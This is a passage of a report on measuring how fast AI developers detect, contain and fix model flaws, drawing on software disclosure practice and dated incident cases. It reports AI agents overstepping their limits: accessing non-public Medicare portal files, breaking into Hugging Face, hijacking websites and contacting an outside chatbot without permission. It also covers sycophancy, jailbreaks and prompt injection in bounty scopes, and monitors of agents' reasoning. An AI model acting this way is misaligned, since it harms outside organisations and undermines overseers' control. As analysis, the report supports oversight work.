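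Something like this may have happened in figures from Cobalt, a security-testing firm, on its customers' language-model applications. Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reported that customers fixed only 21% of serious findings in these applications, against 69% across all its tests, but that the fixes took a mean of 19 days, the fastest of any category. A year later, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reported that the share fixed had risen to 38% and the time to 36 days. Cobalt says customers had fixed the easy flaws first and were now tackling harder ones. That is plausible, but Cobalt sells the tests and gives no breakdown by difficulty to support it. The comparison is also weakened because Cobalt called the figure a mean in the first publication and a median in the second.

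Neither figure is a median for all the serious findings, because 62% are still unfixed and the median finding has no fix date yet. Readers need the full curve, which shows the share of flaws still open at each number of days after detection. In the ten-flaw example, 50% are open after 12 days, 30% after 28 days and 20% after 90. The curve gives both the median and the 90-day share. It can also include flaws that are still open, provided the calculation accounts for censoring, meaning that their final fix times are not yet known.

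The slow end of the curve matters because long-lasting problems affect more people. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives an example in which the median service outage lasts 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The mean is just over an hour, but the average outage that a customer runs into lasts about six hours, because longer outages affect more customers. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the six hours as the customers' time to recovery. By his own formula, the remaining wait is half that, since customers arrive partway through, but three hours is still far longer than the mean. Similarly, a language-model flaw that nobody contains for a year reaches many more users than ten flaws that last a day each, but a median alone would hide the year-long flaw.

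Monthly means can also change even when incident lengths come from the same distribution. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated months of 25 incidents each, all drawn from one distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly mean started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in month three, fell back below 5 by month eight and rose sharply in month twelve. A manager could easily have found a reason for each change, though all of them were random. The distribution was chosen to have an extremely long tail, but Davidovič, in Google's report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, also concluded from simulations that mean times are poorly suited to analysing trends.

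Switching to a median doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. According to jabenninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration*, Davidovič found that medians and 95th percentiles did not work well either. The same analysis simulated how many incidents it takes to detect a real improvement, using an average that gives less weight to extreme values. With 100 incidents before the improvement and 100 after, the test detected a 10% improvement only 8% of the time and a 50% improvement 98% of the time. Detecting the 10% improvement reliably took 4,000 incidents on each side. So a developer that fixes a few dozen serious flaws a year could hope to show that it had become much faster, but not slightly faster.

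### Counting failures

Suppose that users report 120 failures in 40 million conversations in one year, and 300 failures in 150 million conversations the next. The number of reported failures is 2.5 times as high, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2 per million conversations. If the failures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 18% to 46%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

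The failure rate measures the risk a user takes in one conversation, and the failure count measures how much harm there is to deal with. Both are useful, but only the rate bears on whether the model fails less often. Chen and colleagues found that generative-AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which they attribute to the millions of new users. They don't publish usage figures, so we can't tell from the increase whether the service had become more or less reliable per request.

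A failure rate has to be based on the conversations in which the failure could have happened, not on all conversations. If a model failed 300 times in 150 million conversations in its second year, but half of the conversations were one-line requests in which the failure was impossible, its rate was 4 per million. That is a third higher than a first-year rate of 3 per million. Developers have these numbers, but outsiders usually have to estimate them.

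A falling overall rate can also hide a rise in the worst failures. Suppose 6 of the 120 failures in the first year were severe, and 45 of the 300 in the second. The severe rate has doubled, from 0.15 to 0.30 per million, while the overall rate has fallen by a third. The severe rate matters most, but it is the hardest to measure because severe failures are rare. With only six in the first year, the doubling could still be chance. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose reporting how often failures occur in each severity class, because an average counts a badly rewritten meeting note the same as an unauthorised action on a customer's account. For the most severe classes, they want a fixed cap on the probability of failure that improvements elsewhere cannot offset. They also want the cap to hold for each group of users separately, since an acceptable average can hide a high rate for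 one group.

Severity also affects how long incidents stay open. In Chen and colleagues' data, minor incidents stayed open longest because engineers had more urgent work. They were also the most common, so a single average would largely measure how long Microsoft leaves minor incidents waiting.

### A minimum set

Five of these metrics, each split by severity, would be enough to show whether models fail less often and get fixed faster, but any one of them would mislead if a developer published it alone.

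- Failures per million uses would show whether users are safer, but a new flaw that has caused only a few failures so far would barely affect it.
- Time to detect would show how long flaws go unnoticed. It leaves out the flaws that nobody has found, and it can get worse when a developer starts looking harder and finds old ones.
- Time to contain would show how quickly the developer stops the harm. A developer could score well by switching off features and never repairing anything.
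- The curve for time to fix, with its median and the share still open after 90 days, would show whether repairs happen. It can't show whether they last.
- The recurrence rate, over a period of at least 180 days, would show whether they last. A developer that fixed only its easiest flaws could have a recurrence rate of zero.

The share of flaws that the developer finds first is also worth publishing, but it depends heavily on how hard outsiders look, and measuring it requires careful records of who found each flaw. In Microsoft's data, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. That suggests the monitors were worse at noticing problems with AI. But those people included Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, so outsiders could have found any share up to 38.3% first.

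It would be better still to publish the dates of release, detection, containment, fix, verification and any relapse for each flaw. Readers could then calculate all the durations themselves, and a developer couldn't improve its record by changing which ones it reports.

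## What software security learned from timing its fixes

Makers of ordinary software already publish several of these dates for each security hole they fix. They follow a process called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a hole tells the maker privately and withholds the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. The aim is to fix holes before attackers learn of them. Researchers have used the dates from this process to measure how long fixes take.

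### How a security hole gets its dates

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, sets out most of the steps. A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher reports the hole privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the software. The report may go through a bug bounty, which is a scheme that pays for valid reports, or through a coordinator such as the Zero Day Initiative.
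2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks that the hole is real. At about this point an authorised issuer, often the vendor itself, reserves a number on a worldwide list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
3. A deadline runs from the day of the report. Researchers commonly allow 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120. After that they can publish the details even if no repair exists.
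4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch. Some vendors do this on fixed days, such as Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday.
5. The issuer publishes the CVE record, which makes the number public.
6. The vendor publishes an advisory, usually alongside the patch, that describes the hole and the repair.
7. If attackers use the hole, the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds its number to a public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

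The patch, the advisory and reports of any attack all use the same CVE number, so an outsider can match them and calculate the time between them. A vendor can't keep a vulnerability off the list by ignoring it, because a researcher who gets no answer can get a CVE number from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's help. One such issuer, VulDB, assigned 44% of the CVE numbers for Chinese firms' products in Mosk's data.

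Time to fix is the number of days from the private report to the patch. CVE records give only the reservation and publication dates, so *SoK* took report dates from the Zero Day Initiative's advisories and Google Chrome's public bug tracker. Time to detect is harder to measure, because somebody has to work out which release introduced the vulnerability. *SoK* could date most vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others. Among those it could date, people reported severe vulnerabilities at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026, and old vulnerabilities made up a larger share of the total. Measured time to detect therefore got longer as tools for finding vulnerabilities improved.

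A patch protects nobody until it is installed. In large organisations, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. A developer that runs a language model on its own servers avoids this delay, so its time to fix would be closer to how long users are exposed to the fault.

### A decade of fix times

The Zero Day Initiative's medians of 96 to 119 days come from 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, sampled from every quarter since 2016. They show no lasting improvement over ten years. The sample covers only vulnerabilities that vendors fixed, and none of its advisories credits an AI system. The latest quarter has the highest median, 148 days, but it is based on only 28 cases from six weeks.

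The yearly medians are all just below the programme's 120-day deadline. Mosk's figures are consistent with this pattern. Among holes that the programme reported to a group of large US firms before April 2026, the firms fixed only 28% within 90 days. Many vendors probably schedule the work to meet the deadline, in which case the medians reflect the deadline as much as the vendors' ability. An AI developer that accepted a 90-day limit might likewise keep taking about 80 days even as its engineers improved.

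Chrome did get faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. Its median was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. It isn't clear why, but developers of AI systems often point them at memory errors, which a crash can confirm, so Chrome's engineers may have had less to check. These figures also cover just one product from a wealthy company, and *SoK* has no comparable figure for any other vendor.

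These times held steady even though vendors and researchers were publishing far more holes. Between January and October 2026 the CVE list gained 89,749 records, against 39,638 over the same months of 2025. But a median fix time covers only the vulnerabilities that were fixed, and *SoK* found that the share of reports that ever get fixed varies enormously.

| How the reports arrived | Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
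|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, an automated tester | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Selected and sent to outside maintainers | Project Zero, a Google research team | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| Sent in bulk to outside maintainers | syzbot, an automated tester of Linux | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
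| | Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Patch the Planet, run by the firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| | XBOW, an AI agent | 1,060 | 12% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly. As with Cobalt's findings, there is no median fix time for all the reports yet, though the median for the 165 alone could look excellent.

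The programmes differ in too many ways to blame bulk reporting alone. Some totals run up to November 2026 and probably include reports that maintainers had only just received. Other reports were wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, while wolfSSL, an encryption project, confirmed 97%. The problem also began before AI systems were finding many holes, since syzbot's 26% comes from 2019 to 2023.

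By contrast, three vendors that scanned their own code shipped fixes many times faster than before. A language model's developer is in a similar position because it controls the weights, filters and servers. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model is more like an outside maintainer with many reports to handle, and it may not be able to make the repair itself.

A released patch can also be inadequate. *SoK* cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The Zero Day Initiative's series measures time until release, so it would count such a patch as a fix.

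Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers move. In each year since 2022, the holes that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record took a median of between two and five days to get there. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day the record came out. The security firm Mandiant reports a much larger change. In its data for 2018 and 2019, the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch. For 2025, it estimates an average of 7 days before the patch. The two series use different starting points and different sets of holes, so they can both be right.

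### What happened to fix times under Project Glasswing

If AI helps a vendor find many more holes, its engineers may fall behind on repairs. Mosk tested this using Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security holes. Twelve launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, had access by April 2026, and IBM joined in May. Mosk compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms excluded by Anthropic's terms. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra holes per firm each month.

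To measure repair speed, Mosk used 658 security holes that the Zero Day Initiative reported to 116 vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. These reports came from outside, so their number didn't depend on what the firms found with the new model. After gaining access to the model, the Glasswing firms took an estimated 28% less time to fix these holes, compared with other non-Chinese vendors. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 54% less time to 13% more. The data are good evidence against a large slowdown but weak evidence of a speed-up.

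Mosk also looked at groups such as Debian and Red Hat, which package other people's software into versions of Linux and whose security teams had no access to the model. Their median time to ship a fix for a hole in a Glasswing firm's software stayed at one day. The share of these holes they fixed within 90 days fell by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, though this could easily be chance, and a fall of more than about 11 points is unlikely.

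As Mosk notes, both tests cover only disclosed vulnerabilities. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities within a month, most of them not yet disclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The undisclosed thousands may be duplicates or mistakes, or they may be waiting for an engineer. Neither test would detect a long queue.

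Another of Mosk's figures shows how easily a duration can mislead. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22 for the Glasswing firms, but this may be because they reserved numbers later, not because they fixed holes faster. The firms were now finding about 32 holes a month each themselves, up from 4, and a vendor that finds its own hole may not reserve a number until the patch is ready. An AI developer could make its fixes look faster in the same way, by opening a ticket for a flaw only once it had a repair to test.

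### Where the routine breaks down for AI flaws

Some flaws in AI products fit this routine well. If a chatbot lets one customer read another's files, the vendor can repair the code much as it would for any other security hole. Flaws in what a model says or does fit the routine badly, for several reasons.

Flaws in AI models usually lack a shared identifier. The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed use forms with between 7 and 53 fields and sort flaws in incompatible ways. A jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its rules, may work on models from several developers, and the person who finds it has to report it to each of them separately. Even a single developer may have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. If one developer learns of the jailbreak in March and another in May, outsiders have no common number to help them recognize that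 it was the same flaw or compare the two repairs.

AI flaws often have no private report either. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a hole is hard to find, so it can stay secret while the vendor fixes it. By one estimate in *SoK*, other people independently discover only about 5.7% of privately held holes each year. The assumption was already becoming less reliable in software by October 2026, when three parties reported the same hole in the programming language PHP within six weeks. It hardly applies to a flaw like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which millions of people could run into in the same weekend, leaving no single report from which to start the clock.

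A software advisory can tell users which release contains the repair, but this is also harder for a model, because what runs behind its name can change without notice. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location before they can fix a flaw. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

In software, a researcher can often supply an input that triggers a security flaw every time, and the developer can rerun it to check the patch. But an AI model may fail only occasionally on a given request. Suppose it gives out a home address once in 200 tries on average. A developer that repeats the request 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The developer would have the same chance of seeing no failure after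 a repair that had no effect.

### Disagreement about what is a flaw

Developers may not consider even a reproducible failure to be a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from the market lists of the research firm Gartner. Of these, 168 (64%) had some channel through which outsiders could report a security problem, but only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel.

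The policies ran up to August 2025, and more than fifteen companies had changed their AI rules that year, so the shares are probably higher now. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of the rest. That is a hopeful sign for timing, because companies that make such promises presumably record when a report arrived and when they answered it.

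Whether the companies accept a flaw depends heavily on its kind. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucination (a model's invention of facts) in 1 of 7. The most common reasons for exclusion were that a flaw had no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies said that the failures could not be reproduced reliably, and two said that they could not be patched.

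These exclusions may be sensible for a scheme that pays for each valid report, since a company could otherwise pay thousands of people for the same invented fact. Some companies also take reports of AI problems through a separate channel without paying for them. But a flaw that a company excludes from its list never gets a detection date or a fix date, and leaving out the flaws that are hardest to repair shortens the company's average time to fix.

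Piao and colleagues matched the companies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Most concerned the content that AI systems produced, which the bounties tend to exclude. In software, if a vendor disputes a vulnerability, the researcher can seek a CVE number elsewhere. A person who reports a harmful AI answer to a public database gets an entry, but nobody can attach a fix date to it without a matching record at the developer.

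### A common form

Longpre and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws in any AI system. They developed it with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the questions that follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to about 30. The form then produces a machine-readable report and can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

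This would help with identification, because every recipient would get the same description of the same flaw, and reporters wouldn't have to fill in the same information repeatedly. But by design FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so each recipient would still have to supply the later dates, and somebody would have to gather them under one number. The evidence that the form works is also early. Security researchers tried prototypes on flaws they had found before, and their comments led to improvements, but Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

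### The fields of an AI flaw record

Two dates are enough to calculate a duration, but to measure time to fix, a record also has to establish what the developer fixed and whether the change worked.

| Field | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| An identifier that developers and databases share | Joins duplicate reports, and links a relapse to the original flaw |
| The rule that the model broke, and the severity | Establishes that the behaviour is a flaw, and which other flaws to compare it with |
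| Model, dated version, app or endpoint, location, system prompt and tools | Identifies the system that the developer has to repair |
| The requests used, the number of trials and failures, and how somebody judged them | Gives the failure rate before the repair |
| The limit set in advance, and the failure rate after the repair | Shows whether the change meets the test for a fix |
| Date of detection, and the event that set it | Starts the clock |
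| Date when the fix was live for all affected users | Stops the clock |
| Status on a stated day: open, contained, fixed, rejected or retired | Keeps flaws without a fix date in the calculation |

The record should state which event sets the detection date. Otherwise, a developer that switched from counting from users' first complaints to counting from the start of a formal investigation would seem to fix failures faster without working any faster. The developer should use the same event throughout or publish both dates.

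Rejected reports need to stay in the record with the reason for rejection. Readers could then calculate the time to fix with and without them, and see whether a developer had improved its figures by narrowing its definition of a flaw. Withdrawing a model that still has an open flaw contains the flaw without fixing it, so the entry should stay open until tests on the successor show whether it has the flaw too.

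An outsider can supply some of the record, such as the requests, the number of trials and the date of the report. Only the developer knows when it accepted that the flaw was real, what it changed, and when the change reached every server. Some evidence can't go into a public record. Requests that reveal how to get dangerous help may have to stay private until a fix is live, and possessing an example of child sexual abuse material can be a crime. For those flaws, the public record could hold the dates, counts and status, which are enough to calculate the time to fix, while the proper authority keeps the evidence.

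## Dating failures and fixes from developers' own records

Some of the dates for such a record are already public, scattered across documents that developers write for other purposes. Each kind of document covers a different part of a flaw's history.

### What each kind of document records

Release notes can show when a flaw began, but only if they mention the change that caused it. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes gave too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. Release notes are less likely to mention changes to servers. The misrouting bug became much worse after 29 August 2025, when Anthropic made what it calls a routine change to how it spread requests across its machines.

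System cards report how a model did in tests before release, often with failure rates and each test's conditions, but contain little about what happened afterwards. OpenAI publishes them for big launches, so an update like the sycophantic one goes out without a card.

Status pages mainly record whether a service is running. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026) quotes the notice on OpenAI's page from 20 August 2026, when people could not log in to ChatGPT. Such an outage is easy to date because a login either works or fails. A drop in answer quality is harder to date and reaches status pages late. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status entry for that summer's bugs, opened on 9 September, 35 days after the first bug began.

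Postmortems are the best source because they usually give a failure's start date, cause and repair. But developers choose when to write them, and are much less likely to do so for flaws that few people noticed. Anthropic said it doesn't usually share so much detail about its servers, but did so for the 2025 bugs because of their scope and complexity.

Transparency reports typically count a developer's actions against users, such as account bans, and governments' requests for data. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection, and the count doesn't show how often the model gave help it was supposed to refuse.

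Bug-bounty pages list what a company will pay for and sometimes how soon it will reply. They don't normally list the reports the company has received, and many exclude failures in what a model says. Security flaws in ordinary software are easier to trace. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that a software supplier's release notes list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. The agents' own behaviour has no CVE number.

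### Nine dated cases

The table below combines the dates from these documents for nine cases. "Detected" gives the earliest date by which the developer evidently knew of the failure, and "fixed" includes reverting to an earlier version or setting. A dash means the documents give no separate date.

In the last two cases OpenAI was testing or training models internally, so they are not failures of deployed models as this report defines them. They belong here because staff still had to notice the behaviour and stop it. In one, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into non-public files on a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. In the other, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

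The dates for Claude Code come from Anthropic's April 2026 account. The dates for the Medicare portal come mostly from emails tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in chronological order. The main sources for the attack on Hugging Face are OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

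| Case | Began | Detected | Contained | Fixed | Disclosed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, 2025 | 24 April | 27 April | 27 April | 29 April | 2 May, after a shorter notice that week | OpenAI, from user feedback and its own monitoring |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 5 August | Late August or early September | – | 4 September; everywhere by 18 September | 9 September | Users |
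| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | 25 August | By 2 September | – | 2 September | 17 September | Users, then Anthropic |
| Fault in how Claude picks words, 2025 | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | 4 to 12 September | Undated | 9 September | Anthropic for one model, users for another |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default, 2026 | 4 March | March | – | 7 April | 23 April | Users |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | 26 March | By 10 April | – | 10 April | 23 April | Users |
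| Claude Code's instruction to be brief, 2026 | 16 April | By 20 April | – | 20 April | 23 April | Anthropic, in tests that followed complaints |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 2026 | 18 June | By 12 August | – | Repairs under way on 14 September | 10 September to the government, 24 September to the public | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 to 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face's security hole by 16 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately |

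Most of the start and fix dates are accurate to within a day or so, but the accounts disagree in places. Anthropic's postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the start of the word-picking fault. It was published on 17 September but gives 18 September as the end of the rollout on Amazon's cloud, so that date was either a forecast or a later edit. A single fault can also end on different days for different models. Willison quotes a status notice that Claude Opus 4.1 performed worse for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. Judging by the dates, this was the stray-characters bug, which affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

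Detection dates are much less certain. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began investigating in late August, but according to the status entry of 9 September, the company opened an incident "last week". Published dates can also change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure for the attack's length in Hugging Face's detailed account of 27 July was later corrected.

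The delay in the Medicare case was 83 days, not the 84 usually given. The agent got in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in UTC. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. Counting from the UTC date of the first event to the Australian date of the second gives 84. An error of one day makes little difference here, but it would be large for a flaw that lasted three days.

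The table omits two similar cases because their dates come from press reports, not the companies' own accounts. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, Google reportedly confirmed a breach that happened in May. These dates show that the public found out three or four months later, but not when the developers did.

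### Noticing took longer than repairing

In most of these cases the developer took longer to notice the flaw than to stop it. OpenAI did not recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy for three of the five days it lasted. If Anthropic began investigating the misrouting bug in the first week of September, at least 27 of the 30 days before the first repair had already passed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare access. In the attack on Hugging Face, the first confirmed leak of internal data came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An alert reached OpenAI's security staff more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and they began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after that.

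Anthropic gives several reasons why the 2025 bugs were hard to detect. Its tests didn't pick up the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These controls protect users but make faults harder to reproduce.

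In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Seven months later, users again found the problems first. The new tests may still have worked, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code itself and the model behind the endpoint was fine. The deleted-reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, and two unrelated internal experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code, with enough context, to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only Opus 4.7 found the bug. This is mildly encouraging about detection, but it is one bug, and Anthropic already knew where to look.

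Repairs were quick partly because most of these flaws came from a recent change that engineers could undo. They can't fix prompt injection this way because no earlier version is free of it. A table built from postmortems is unlikely to include such a flaw, because developers usually write postmortems after fixing a problem.

Some delays came after the problem was detected. Soon after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning setting on 4 March, users told the company that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the lower default, and the company didn't restore the old one until 7 April. It spent most of those 34 days deciding whether the change was a mistake. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August but didn't email the government for another 29 days. The email went to a public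 inbox, where nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours.

The July attack also shows why the choice of detection date matters. OpenAI's timeline traces its agents' misuse of an internal server back to 20 April. That server failed late on 4 July, and staff opened a security incident on 5 July, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, but by 8 July agents were reaching the internet through it. If detection means seeing suspicious activity, OpenAI detected the problem before the attack, and its first repair failed within two days. If it means understanding that its agents had attacked another company, the date is 20 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both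 companies were investigating the same event.

OpenAI has since set itself a target that outsiders could in principle check. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company believes these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the monitors on an incident it had already studied in detail, so the next unfamiliar incident will be a better test.

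### Why these cases don't make a trend

Whether repairs got faster from 2025 to 2026 in these cases depends on whether one of them counts as a flaw. Counting from the start of each flaw to its repair, the four cases from 2025 lasted 5, 8, 18 and 30 days, if the word-picking fault ended with its last rollback. The three Claude Code cases from 2026 lasted 4, 15 and 34 days, so the median rose slightly, from 13 days to 15. But Anthropic lowered the reasoning default on purpose and told users about it, so one could reasonably call that change an unpopular decision rather than a flaw. Without it, the 2026 median falls to 9.5 days.

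Adding the Medicare and Hugging Face cases would make the comparison worse, because a drop in code quality and a break-in at another company have little in common except that a language model was involved. With so few cases, it would also be impossible to detect anything but a very large change.

The more serious problem is that developers' records can omit cases. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, wrote on 7 September that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident earlier in the year in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees acknowledged having known about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found further sites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had acted without permission.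 A table that relied only on the company's announcements up to August would have missed these cases.

Outside review helps, but the developer often decides what the reviewers look at. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the attack on Hugging Face. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. That window excludes the security incident OpenAI opened on 5 July and the alert on 19 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of how quickly it detected and stopped the attack.

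More old cases will probably turn up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025. Any breach it finds will have gone undetected for months, which will lengthen the measured time to detect. Developers also did not generally publish such cases, and legal duties to report may change which ones appear.

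### Failure rates from real use

Developers could avoid many of these problems by publishing how often each generation of a model fails in real use, measured the same way each time. OpenAI came close when it reported that ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often after GPT-5.1. The figure covers answers to real users, and counting a word doesn't require judging whether each answer is a failure. But a raw count can't separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask about, and few serious failures can be found by searching for a word.

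Anthropic's 2025 postmortem also gives figures from real traffic, which differ widely depending on whether they count requests or users. The misrouting bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than the overall rate suggests. These figures measure exposure to the bug rather than failures, because Claude could still answer well from the wrong server, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it did.

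Developers more often publish rates from tests. After the July attack, OpenAI ran unreleased models with ChatGPT's settings and system prompt. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that their tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x". The word "can" probably means that some comparisons showed smaller drops, and nobody knows how closely the tests resemble real work. The tests also compare two ways of running the same model, so they measure containment, not repair.

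Users' ratings are a poor substitute for a measured failure rate. Murphy and Underwood complain that AI companies are in effect outsourcing quality assurance to their users. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release liked it, so a failure rate based on thumbs-down ratings could have fallen just as the flaw appeared. Developers could get a useful figure by taking a random sample of real conversations and judging the old and new models in the same way. Privacy makes this awkward, but an automated judge could count failures without an engineer reading the conversations.

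### Pauses and shelved releases

A developer can also correct a problem by stopping work or cancelling a release. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model most involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It also put strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". In August, according to Axios, OpenAI also took a two-week pause from the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic described similar steps, including a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

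These measures didn't end the problem at OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models work with tools. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

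A pause is a form of containment, and its main drawback is delay, which matters a lot to a company in a race. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June, so the suspension wasn't a correction, but it gives some idea of the commercial cost of taking a model away. Tom's Hardware counts 18 days offline, during which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, led the benchmarks among models that people could use.

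Smaller corrections have drawbacks too. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had already cancelled and that others felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks. Stricter filters can also hinder later repairs. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead.

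A shelved release is the hardest correction to count because the public never uses the model, so it adds nothing to exposure and produces no incidents. If a developer shelved its worst models, the failure rate that users experience would fall, even if the models it trained were failing more often. To interpret the trend correctly, readers would need the developer to publish test results for the models it didn't release. They would also need to know whether the developer could still stop in time if a failure were irreversible, which a list of successful pauses can't show.

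## Testing deployed models repeatedly

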